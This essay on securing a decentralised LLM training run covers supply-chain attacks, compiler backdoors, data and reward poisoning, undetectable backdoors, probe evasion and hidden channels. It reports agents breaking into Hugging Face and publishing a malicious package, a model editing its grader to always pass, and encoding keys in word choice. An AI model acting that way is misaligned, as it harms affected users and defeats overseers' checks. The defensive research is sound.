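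A patient attacker's backdoor can also stay undetected for longer than the waiting period. In 2024 a backdoored release of xz, a widely used compression library, was public for nearly five weeks before Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor. He noticed it because logins on his machine took half a second longer than usual.

### Matching the program to its source

Programmers usually inspect source code, but computers run a package built from it. In the March attack, LiteLLM's GitHub page had no release that matched the malicious package. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai post, uses the attack to illustrate the danger of such mismatches. In October, the official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* notes, and the malicious package had a genuine signature. The signature proved that LiteLLM's system had built the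 package, but not that the system had used the right source.

A reproducible build lets outsiders check whether a published package matches its source. The developers make the same source and tools produce exactly the same file every time, much as bitwise reproducible training produces exactly the same results. They have to remove details that vary between builds, such as the date and the order in which the computer lists files. Then several people who don't share accounts or machines build the package and compare hashes. Anyone who had built LiteLLM 1.107.0 from the official source this way would have got a different file from the one on PyPI.

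This check assumes that the build tools are honest. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 how a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, could hide a backdoor that appears in no source code:

1. Thompson changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
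2. He adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. He compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both changes from the source.

The source is now clean, but compiling it with the official compiler produces another corrupted compiler. Reproducible builds don't reveal the problem, because everyone who uses that compiler gets the same corrupted file and the hashes match.

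David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, S is its source and T is an unrelated compiler. The tester compiles S with T to get a program X. X's instructions differ from A's, because T translates differently, but X should behave exactly as S specifies. The tester then compiles S with X to get Y.

If A is a faithful translation of S, X and A are two translations of the same source, so they produce the same output from the same input. Compiling S with A gives A again, so compiling S with X must give a Y that matches A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trick, Y will lack it and the files will differ. T can have other backdoors, as long as it has none that recognises A's source and corrupts it in the same way. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the test successfully to GCC, a major open-source compiler.

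Outsiders can't rebuild all the software in a training run from source, because Nvidia doesn't publish the source of the program that produces the final instructions for its GPUs. And even a perfect build would include any malicious code in the source.

### Files that contain only numbers

A file of model weights in the traditional PyTorch format can contain commands as well as data. The format uses pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and one possible instruction is to call a function. A malicious file can therefore make Python download and run a program as soon as someone loads it.

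Safetensors, a file format from the AI company Hugging Face, removes this possibility because it has no instruction for calling a function. The file starts with the length of a header, followed by the header itself, which lists each block of weights with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file is plain numbers. The loader only needs to check that the positions make sense and copy the numbers.

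PyTorch's maintainers chose a different remedy. In 2025 they made the default a restricted mode that accepts only a short list of pickle instructions. This approach is harder to get right, and the same release fixed a flaw that had let malicious files run code even in the restricted mode.

A safe format protects only the weights file. Some models come with Python code that describes an unusual architecture, and a user who agrees to run it gives the model's publisher the same access that a library's publisher has. The weights themselves may also encode a backdoor, which no file format can prevent.

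### Giving each module only what it needs

Hashes and builds can't protect the group from a module that was malicious when it was chosen. Isolation limits what such a module can reach. Each node could divide its work among separate programs:

- The data loader reads the training files and passes batches to the trainer. It has no network access.
- The trainer uses the GPU and its own checkpoints. It has no network access and no keys.
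- A small courier program signs updates and sends them to a few approved addresses. It holds the signing key but never loads PyTorch.
- Code that the model writes runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the node deletes after each test.
- The grader runs outside that virtual machine. It receives the output and returns a score.

A malicious library in the trainer would have no passwords to steal and no direct way to send data out. It could still hide data in the updates, because the courier forwards whatever the trainer produces and a compressed update of 1.75 gigabits has plenty of room for it. The node should therefore keep secrets away from the trainer as well as block its network access.

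A machine that is allowed to request credentials is as sensitive as the credentials themselves. In November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that the malware searched for stored credentials and also requested new ones from cloud services. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells software development environments, recommends building software on machines that exist for only one job, with credentials that expire within an hour and no connections to unapproved addresses.

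Code that the model writes should get the strictest isolation. During a badly configured security test in 2026, an Anthropic model published a malicious package on PyPI, and the package then ran on outsiders' computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, where many teams get their weights and datasets.

A model can spoil its own training without attacking anyone. If the grader runs in the same program as the model's code and counts how many tests pass, the code can change the function that compares answers so that it always returns "correct". Reinforcement learning will then make the model more likely to write such code again. Keeping the grader and the expected answers in another virtual machine prevents this particular trick.

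Isolation software also has flaws. Containers, the usual way to separate programs in a cluster, share the host's operating system, so a flaw in that system can let a program escape. Virtual machines provide a stronger barrier, but the trainer needs direct access to a GPU and its large, complicated driver. In July 2025, Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's container software that could let an attacker take over the machine with a three-line configuration file.

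### The volunteer's side

So far the group has been protecting its training run from other people's code. Volunteers worry about the project's code, because they have no more reason to trust the project than it has to trust them, and it asks them to run its client for weeks on computers that may also hold bank details and family photographs.

Volunteer computing dealt with the problem of untrusted software long before language models. BOINC, the software that later ran SETI@home, lets each project sign its programs with a private key, and its developers advise keeping that key on a computer with no network connection. Someone who breaks into the project's server then can't send malicious programs to the volunteers. BOINC can also run the programs under a separate user account that can't read the volunteer's files.

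The forty-node group could add a reproducible build, so that volunteers know their client matches the published source. Its members could run the client in a virtual machine or on a dedicated computer, and allow connections only to the addresses the training run needs. These precautions also help the project by making it harder for malware on a volunteer's computer to reach the client's signing key.

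Updates are the main vulnerability, because whoever controls automatic updates controls forty computers. The nodes need compatible software, so a project will want to update every client at once. To reduce the risk, the client could require three of five developers to sign each update, each with a key on a separate device. The client must enforce this rule itself, because a rule on the volunteers' own computers would survive the theft of an account token. Wang notes that in October the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove LiteLLM's approval rule, which was a setting in the account that the token controlled.

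Some measures that protect the project leave the volunteer worse off. Pluralis's Authorizer requires contributors to reveal their machine and software for inspection. Sealed hardware goes further and hides the running program from the computer's owner. A volunteer should accept sealed hardware only if the source is public and the hardware's signed measurement matches a build that they or someone they trust has reproduced.

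### Two programs for the same job

An isolated module can still do its own job badly. A kernel with no network access can return wrong numbers, and a data loader can pick the wrong text. One remedy is to have two teams write the module separately and compare the results.

This works best if the two versions fail on different inputs. If each fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, all from the same specification. Each version went through a million tests. Six never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected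 if the failures had been independent.

The programmers had worked separately, but some cases were difficult for everyone. In machine learning, two libraries from different companies may also call the same Nvidia routine for matrix multiplication. Two teams that asked the same AI model to write their kernels might receive code with the same mistake.

Using two versions of a module from different suppliers probably protects better against sabotage than against error. A person who has bribed or hacked one supplier usually has no influence over the other, and there is no reason for a saboteur's change to appear by chance in both versions. The inventory has to show that the two versions don't share a component, because an attack on a shared component could corrupt both.

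The group could write a second, simple version of each kernel for an ordinary processor and compare the two versions' outputs on one input in a thousand. The second version doesn't need to be fast. The comparison would have to allow for rounding differences, and it would miss a kernel that gives wrong results only on rare inputs.

### Testing a matrix product without repeating it

For some jobs, such as matrix multiplication, checking the answer takes much less work than producing it, so the group doesn't need a second version. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check matrix products in 1977.

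Suppose an untrusted kernel multiplies two matrices, A and B, and returns C. The checker picks a random vector r, whose entries are each 0 or 1, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C = AB, the two are equal for every r. For example, let

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the kernel returns C = [19 22; 43 51]. With r = (1, 1):

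Br = (11, 15)

A(Br) = (41, 93)

Cr = (41, 94)

The second entries differ, so the checker rejects C. It also finds the error with r = (0, 1), since A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51). With r = (1, 0) or (0, 0), both sides agree and the checker misses the error. Two of the four possible vectors therefore reveal the error.

The chance of missing an error is never more than a half. Let D = AB − C, the matrix of errors, and suppose the entry in row i and column j isn't zero. Row i of Dr is

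Dᵢⱼrⱼ + (the contribution of the other entries of r)

If those other entries are held fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by Dᵢⱼ, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two values. Each value is equally likely, so at least half of all vectors reveal the error. The probability that ten independent vectors all miss it is at most 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

The test takes less arithmetic than recomputing the product because it multiplies matrices only by vectors. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the full product takes 8,192³ multiplications, or about 550 billion. Each trial of the test computes three matrix-vector products, Br, A(Br) and Cr, each of which takes 8,192² multiplications, or about 67 million. One trial therefore takes about 1/2,700 as many multiplications as the full product, and ten trials take about 1/270 as many.

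In practice the test takes longer, because a GPU spends most of it reading the matrices from memory. At 16 bits per number, the three matrices take up about 400 megabytes. An A100 with 80 gigabytes needs about 0.2 milliseconds to read them, compared with at least 3.5 milliseconds to compute the full product. One trial therefore takes up to 6 per cent as long as the product. Ten trials take little longer than one if the checker tests all ten vectors during the same reading.

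The checker must choose r only after the kernel has returned C, or a malicious kernel could introduce errors that cancel when C is multiplied by r. The checker also needs its own code for the matrix-vector products, since the library under test could otherwise falsify the test. That code can be a few dozen lines, far shorter than an optimised kernel and short enough for several people to read.

### Allowing for rounding

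The proof assumes exact arithmetic. A kernel that returns 16-bit numbers rounds almost every entry of C, so the checker needs a tolerance, as it would when replaying a node's work on a different GPU.

Using −1 and 1 as the entries of r, instead of 0 and 1, makes a single wrong entry show up in every trial, because r never multiplies it by zero. The proof still holds. If the entries of C are around 1 in size, rounding to bf16 changes each by about 0.002. A row has 8,192 such errors, and with random signs they add up to roughly √8,192 × 0.002, or 0.18. A tolerance six times that size, about 1.1, would almost never reject a correctly computed result.

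With that tolerance, the checker always catches an entry that is wrong by 100 but does not reliably catch one that is wrong by 0.5. A saboteur might instead change every entry in one row by 0.01. With random signs, these changes add up to about 0.9, so a single trial would catch them only about a quarter of the time, but ten trials would do so about 93 per cent of the time.

The group can reduce the tolerance by having the kernel return C in 32 bits, before the final rounding. The remaining errors come mainly from adding up the products and should be hundreds of times smaller. The test then has to read about a third more data.

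Some other modules can be checked with little computation. If the project has published a hash for every passage of text and a random seed for their order, a node can confirm that the data loader supplied the right batch. For a grader of arithmetic problems, the check is to substitute the answer back into the equation. A grader of essays has no such quick check, so the group would have to compare its scores with those of people or other graders, who may share its mistakes.

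## Testing the trained model for planted behaviour

A training run can pass every check on its computation and still produce a compromised model, because honest nodes will train on any poisoned documents in the data. The forty-node group therefore also has to examine its data and the finished model.

### How a backdoor gets in

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) uses a hidden rule V to describe a backdoor. V outputs 1 for an input with the trigger and 0 for any other. The trigger can be an odd phrase, a style of writing or a statistical pattern spread over a whole text.

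An attacker wants a backdoor that rarely fails on triggered inputs and rarely activates without the trigger. Most experiments report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attack can get past |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | Web pages that the project collects | Replay and proofs, because every node computes correctly |
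| Rewards and practice tasks | Control of a grader or a training environment | Replay of the training steps |
| Poisoned rollouts | One node that generates answers | TOPLOC, if the right model wrote the answer |
| Small false updates | One training node | Loss scoring and robust aggregation, but not replay of that step |
| A pipeline stage | One node in the middle of the model | Monitoring of the loss, but not replay of that stage |
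| Starting weights | Supplying the base model | Every check on the training that follows |

### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. If so, large models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The paper's researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

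The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a few hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

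The study measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data.

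Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger gave the same result. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues found that when they put more poison in each batch, the model needed more of it in total to learn the behaviour. They suspect that a model has to take several successive steps on poisoned data to learn it. If so, an attacker who wants to escape replay can't put all the poison in one batch and has to spread it out, which gives the checker more chances to catch it.

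Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly warns against concluding that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent working in a computer's command line downloads and runs an attacker's script. They poisoned up to 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token dataset, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on it, and then gave each model clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

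When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, the final 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The smaller models did so on 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. A string of odd symbols inserted into the task triggered the command on only 10.5 per cent of prompts, even with the largest model. These figures count a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so 92.7 per cent is compatible with an average of only 8 per cent for a single attempt, which is still alarming in an agent that thousands of people use.

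The 0.1 per cent is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the odd symbols worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. A complicated behaviour therefore seems to need much more poisoned data than gibberish does. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data.

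Planting a behaviour through fine-tuning may take less poisoned data. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, in which the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned a hidden tool call, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed and did not show in the training loss.

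### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. The trainer scores them and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

If three of twelve answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The trainer applies each answer's advantage to every token in that answer, so a strange sentence in the middle of a correct solution is reinforced as strongly as the rest of the solution.

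Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, exploited this in a network whose nodes generate answers and share them. Two of the three work at Gensyn, the company that developed Verde. In the main tests, a malicious node produced a quarter of the answers, and the other nodes trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on every answer they received.

The researchers also tested two defences. In the first, a token check, each node runs an incoming answer through its own model and rejects the answer if any token is outside that model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter model judges whether each answer is correct and free of malicious content.

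| Planted behaviour | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | In almost all answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Failed for 50 rounds, after which the models unlearned it |
| Code that loads an attacker's library | More than 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | More than double the length | Failed | Failed |

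The paper therefore overstates its defences when it claims that they prevent everything except the long answers. The judge also rejected a quarter of the correct solutions in a separate test, and a larger, 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 37 per cent of the answers containing the planted phrase. None of the attackers tried to fool the defences.

The attacker produced the long answers by having the real model write 80 answers to each problem and submitting the longest correct one. TOPLOC can't detect this kind of selection. Blagoev and colleagues suggest combining bitwise reproducible software with a public random seed for each node, so that the seed determines the one answer the node may submit, but they haven't tested this.

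If one node writes all the answers to a problem, it also controls the average they are compared with. Under this arrangement, the false equation worked almost as well with a smaller share of malicious nodes, so it is safer to have several nodes answer each problem.

Most of these planted behaviours appear in ordinary use, where testers could notice them. An attacker could hide them by making them appear only in response to a trigger. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that 200 poisoned samples are enough to plant a triggered jailbreak through reinforcement learning, regardless of dataset size. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), a paper on robot control, presents a backdoor that the supplier of a training simulator can plant without seeing or changing the rewards.

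### From one stage, or a few updates

The attacker in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* controls one of four pipeline stages and never sees the text. During the run, the attacker moves that stage towards a corrupted copy of it, prepared beforehand, by adding the difference between the two in small portions. The experiment trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about finance. The loss hardly changed, but the finished model answered 94 per cent of unsafe prompts when they contained the trigger. After a further round of safety training, it still answered more than 60 per cent. When the attacker instead added the whole difference at the start, safety training removed the backdoor.

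The researchers, several of them from Gensyn, did not test any defences. Their setup had only one node per stage, whereas the forty-node group has five. A plain average would shrink one node's addition to a fifth, but the attacker could offset this by making the addition five times as large. Robust aggregation would limit the effect of the enlarged addition, and replaying the stage should expose any additions that it samples. *SENTINEL*'s verifiers may not help, because Pluralis designed and tested them against attacks that disrupt training.

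When every node holds the whole model, honest updates can gradually remove a backdoor. *DOPA* (2025) describes an earlier method, Neurotoxin, that helps a backdoor persist by putting the malicious change in parameters that honest training is less likely to overwrite.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much honest updates weaken a backdoor when the owner hands the model to one randomly chosen trainer at a time. With half of 100 trainers malicious, the backdoor in a small image classifier worked 99.5 per cent of the time, so honest updates alone gave almost no protection. When the owner also audited 10 per cent of steps and chose a trainer less often each time it was caught cheating, the backdoor's success rate fell to 7.2 per cent. The audits added 2.8 per cent to the running time.

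Their mathematical model helps to estimate what would happen with fewer attackers. In their experiment, two malicious steps installed the backdoor, and it survived up to 27 honest steps in a row. Let p be the chance that a step goes to a malicious trainer and q = 1 − p. The expected time until 28 consecutive honest steps remove the backdoor is

(1 − q²⁸) / (p × q²⁸)

With four attackers among forty trainers, p is 0.1 and this comes to 181 steps. Reinstalling the backdoor takes 10 steps on average if honest steps don't undo the attackers' progress and 100 if they do. Without audits, the model would therefore contain a working backdoor 64 to 95 per cent of the time. These numbers come from one image classifier, but they suggest that a large honest majority isn't enough.

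The defence also requires that attackers not know when training will end, or they could wait until the last few steps to attack. The end point is difficult to keep secret in an open run because the learning rate usually falls on a schedule that every node needs to know.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, and they gave two constructions.

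One way to plant behaviour in a model is to have a digital signature hidden in the input trigger it. The attacker adds a small program to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The program reads inconspicuous details of each input, such as the last digits of certain numbers, and checks whether they form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, it returns the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it returns the original classifier's answer. Someone who can only submit inputs and look at the answers would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. Any efficient tester has a negligible chance of doing so, meaning the chance shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows. A tester who could read the program might still find the signature check.

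The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It works for certain models that start with a large set of random features and train only the layer on top of them. The attacker draws the features from a distribution that has a secret pattern, then follows the normal training procedure on unaltered data. A tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable to tell these features from truly random ones.

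This second proof doesn't cover a transformer in which training changes every layer. It also depends on the attacker controlling the random numbers. The forty nodes could draw their seed jointly, as the validators do in the protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues, and anyone could regenerate the starting weights from that seed. This would stop an attacker from controlling the random numbers, but it wouldn't help a group that starts from somebody else's trained model.

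Kaneko's paper, from October 2026, argues that poisoned data can't carry a backdoor with this kind of cryptographic protection. Suppose the attacker teaches the model the rule V using examples marked as triggered or not. A defender with as many such examples could run the same training and get a model that also follows V. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, and the defender can reconstruct any rule it does install. In experiments on language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender couldn't recover.

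The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, and getting those is usually the difficult part. It might help the forty-node group learn from its logs after an incident, but it gives no way to find the trigger beforehand. It also covers only attackers who tamper with the labels of the training data. A dishonest node can write to the weights through its updates, and Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Andis Draguns and colleagues that puts a cryptographic rule directly into a model's weights. Replay is valuable here because it prevents nodes from altering the weights this way and leaves them only poisoned data, which the theorem does cover.

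*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) asks whether a defender could remove a backdoor without finding it. The paper illustrates the idea with a program P that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y safely, pick a random u and compute

P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

With n = 100, x = 17, y = 25 and u = 60, the inner sums are 77 and 65, and their total is 142, or 42 modulo 100. P never adds 17 and 25 directly, so an error planted on that pair does not affect the result. Each run is right about 61 per cent of the time, since all three additions must be correct, and the majority answer from 101 runs is right about 99 per cent of the time.

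The method works because addition lets the defender replace one question with several random ones. The paper proves similar results for problems whose correct answers follow a function with a suitable mathematical structure, such as a nearly linear one. Nobody knows how to rewrite a request for computer code as several random requests whose answers combine into the correct code.

### Deciding whether to accept the model

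Ordinary benchmarks are nearly useless for detecting backdoors. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned four-billion-parameter models that averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests, against 58.3 for the clean one. If 3,000 ordinary prompts produce no dangerous command, the true rate on such prompts is probably below 0.1 per cent, but this test doesn't measure the rate on prompts that contain the trigger.

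The group should start by tracing its data, which requires a record of each document's source, collection date and hash. If the records match and a proof of data use ties them to the run, nobody swapped documents after the project collected them. The documents may still have been poisoned at the source, even a respectable one. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27 per cent of one common training dataset. That is more than twice the share that Hu and colleagues used. Filters also need to be almost perfect. If a filter removed 99 per cent of Hu and colleagues' 500,000 poisoned documents, 5,000 would remain, and a run with half that many still left a weak backdoor.

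Comparing checkpoints can show whether somebody edited the weights outside the protocol. Under SparseLoCo, the difference between two successive checkpoints should equal the average of the logged updates multiplied by the learning rate, apart from rounding. A match doesn't show that the updates were honest. Once somebody has found a trigger, the group can test it on old checkpoints and go back to one from before the attack. It should test every checkpoint, because backdoors can fade and return, as they did in the experiment by Seddik and colleagues. A binary search could find a backdoor's first appearance among 20 checkpoints in five tests, but only if the backdoor always stayed in place once installed.

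Searching for an unknown trigger is much harder. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about two quadrillion possible three-token triggers, and trying a million per second would take 67 years. Search programs therefore use gradients to find which change to a prompt would make a suspicious output more likely, but the group has to guess what a suspicious output looks like. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), nodes that receive the same small add-on to a model exchange scores and candidate triggers, since one node may not reliably detect a backdoor alone.

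*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 per cent. A clean scan makes the kinds of backdoor the scanner was tested on less likely. It is weaker evidence against a backdoor triggered by an ordinary file path, which doesn't look like a trigger, and no evidence against the signature construction. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme on such attacks, concludes that backdoors remain difficult to detect and remove.

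The group can also examine the model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes detected with high accuracy when certain backdoored models were about to misbehave. But a probe can only detect a backdoor when an input triggers it, so if the probe finds nothing during acceptance tests, the testers may not have tried the trigger. Probes are more useful as alarms after release. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed later that year that an attacker who knows about such a detector can often train the model to evade it.

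Finally, the group could train the model further on data it trusts, though the evidence for this is mixed. In one of the experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean training slowly weakened a backdoor. The file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model went from 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning to 92.7 after reinforcement learning, so the later training did not weaken it. If a known trigger stops working, that backdoor is probably gone or dormant, but others may remain. Without a known trigger, the group can't measure whether the retraining worked. It could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and see how much clean training it takes to remove it, though the attacker's backdoor may last longer.

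Hu and colleagues think the more practical defence is to check an agent's actions before they run. The backdoor they planted needs to fetch a script from the attacker's server. If the agent's machine can connect only to approved addresses, the download fails whether or not anyone has discovered the trigger.

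## Whether these constraints could make the project safer

Some defences against untrustworthy machines, such as blocking access to unapproved network addresses, might also protect people from the model. If so, developers could make an AI project safer by designing it as though no machine or code could be trusted.

Whether these constraints make the project safer depends on the danger in question. Splitting a model's weights among strangers, for example, makes the weights harder to steal but may leave nobody able to switch the model off.

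### Early arguments about distributed AI

Some of the underlying ideas come from ordinary software design. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed running large software systems as markets in which programs pay one another for services and computing time. The proposal is founded on encapsulating and communicating information, access and resources. Encapsulation means one program can't read or alter another's contents and has to send it a request instead. Drexler's 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services describes general AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent.

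People discussing AI on mailing lists in the 1990s knew that volunteers' computers were a problem. Leitl (1998), in *Re: computronium prime-oxide*, noted that some copies of a volunteer code-breaking program contained hidden features. He asked how a distributed AI could guard against such tampering, especially if its code kept changing.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) set out a plan for a self-improving AI. He had given up the idea of running it over the internet because that would have attracted protest and regulation, and too much could have gone wrong. His fallback, if governments banned AI research, was an anonymous, distributed organisation, so he saw distribution as a way to escape control. He looked for safety in the AI's goals, the subject of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

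In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) argues that training on strangers' machines would reduce the risks of advanced AI. Long works at Pluralis Research, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He also describes the most serious objection to his argument.

### A record that outsiders can check

Nodes that don't trust one another have to publish hashes of their data and sign their updates. After the run, an auditor can use these records to check which dataset the nodes used and which participant sent a harmful update. In an ordinary cluster, an engineer with enough access might swap a dataset or edit the weights without leaving evidence an outsider could check.

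Long goes further and overstates the benefit, claiming that a public design and a known mix of data would remove the entire risk of poisoned models. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, and a reader of the full list of documents could easily miss them. An open network also doesn't guarantee open data. Strangers trained the Teutonic model through Bittensor, but its makers haven't named the data.

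A harder problem is that a company could log one run accurately and train a different model on other machines without recording it. Auditors could compare the log with the company's total computing capacity, but they would still miss small runs. For example, 10,000 GPUs supply 21.6 million GPU-hours in 90 days. If the log covers 95 per cent of that, 1.08 million GPU-hours are unaccounted for. Covenant-72B's participants used about 420,000, so with similar GPUs the company could have trained two such models in secret.

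### Fewer people and keys to trust

A small trusted base limits the damage that one corrupt employee or stolen key can do. Suppose thieves have a 5 per cent chance of stealing any given key in a year. If one key is enough to release a model, the yearly risk is 5 per cent. If a release needs three of five keys and the thefts are independent, it is 0.12 per cent. But thefts often aren't independent. In one of the attacks on LiteLLM, a key that the company had forgotten to revoke gave the attackers the tokens of two more engineers.

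*Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* connects AI safety with the principle of least authority, under which each part of a system gets only the permissions it needs. The connection is useful because the AI itself may be the untrustworthy insider, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A node that holds no passwords can't leak any, whether a person or a model controls it.

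People have long disagreed about how much such barriers can achieve against a very capable AI. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* presents the case for relying on them completely, which is that if computer security became as strong as good encryption, a program's intelligence and goals wouldn't matter. In *Re: AI over the Internet*, Yudkowsky (2001) was much less confident in barriers. He wouldn't have wanted to develop an AI on the internet at first, but he didn't expect slow links or firewalls to be much of an obstacle to a mature one.

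Present-day security is far from meeting the condition in the first argument, as the attacks on sealed hardware showed. Even perfect software wouldn't stop a model from persuading someone to give it a key, or from doing harm with permissions it already had, such as writing harmful code when it is allowed to write code. Least authority will probably make accidents rarer and smaller, but it is a poor reason to run a model that its developers believe to be dangerous.

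It would also take time to put in place. A summary of a talk by Miller, in *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems*, warns that the infrastructure people use to cooperate is extremely insecure. The effort an attack takes has so far limited the damage, but AI is already changing that.

### Signals that nobody can read

If modules exchange only specified messages, people can inspect each module separately. For example, inspectors can send thousands of answers to a grader that receives an answer and returns a score, then compare its scores with their own, without understanding the rest of the training system.

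This is much harder when the message is one a neural network has learned to produce. In a model 4,096 values wide, the activations for one token take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per value. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes 17 bits. The activations that pass between two pipeline stages can therefore carry nearly 4,000 times as much information as the token, in a form that people can't read. Pluralis sends a hundredth as many numbers, but they are no easier to interpret.

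Readable text can also hide a message. If a model chooses between "big" and "large" once in each sentence, it can transmit a 256-bit key in 256 sentences, and an inspector might see nothing odd.

Designers can respond by making the messages smaller. A grader that returns only "right" or "wrong" can pass on at most one bit per answer, or 125 kilobytes over a million answers. Designers can't shrink the messages between a model's layers this way, because the model needs rich signals to work. Inspectors should therefore treat a whole model as one module, even if its layers are on forty different machines. They also have to test modules in combination, because a harmless planner and a harmless code-writing tool may be dangerous together.

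### Weights that no participant holds in full

Stealing one pipeline node's files doesn't give a thief a working model. With eight stages and random assignment, a thief who kept rejoining under new names would need about 22 attempts on average to collect all eight.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes to prevent this by repeatedly changing the pieces without changing what they do together. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies by 4, so together they multiply by 12. The network can change the numbers to 6 and 2, and later to 15 and 0.8, without changing the result. A thief who copied the 6 before the second change and the 0.8 after it would have a model that multiplies by 4.8. In a real model, the network multiplies one stage's output by a random matrix T and the next stage's input by its inverse, T⁻¹. The two matrices cancel only if both pieces come from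 the same moment.

Long's standard for this protection is that no group should be able to extract a usable model with less computing power than it would take to train one from scratch. Taken literally, that standard can't be met against all the participants together, since they collectively hold every piece of the model at the same time. It might be met against a minority of them.

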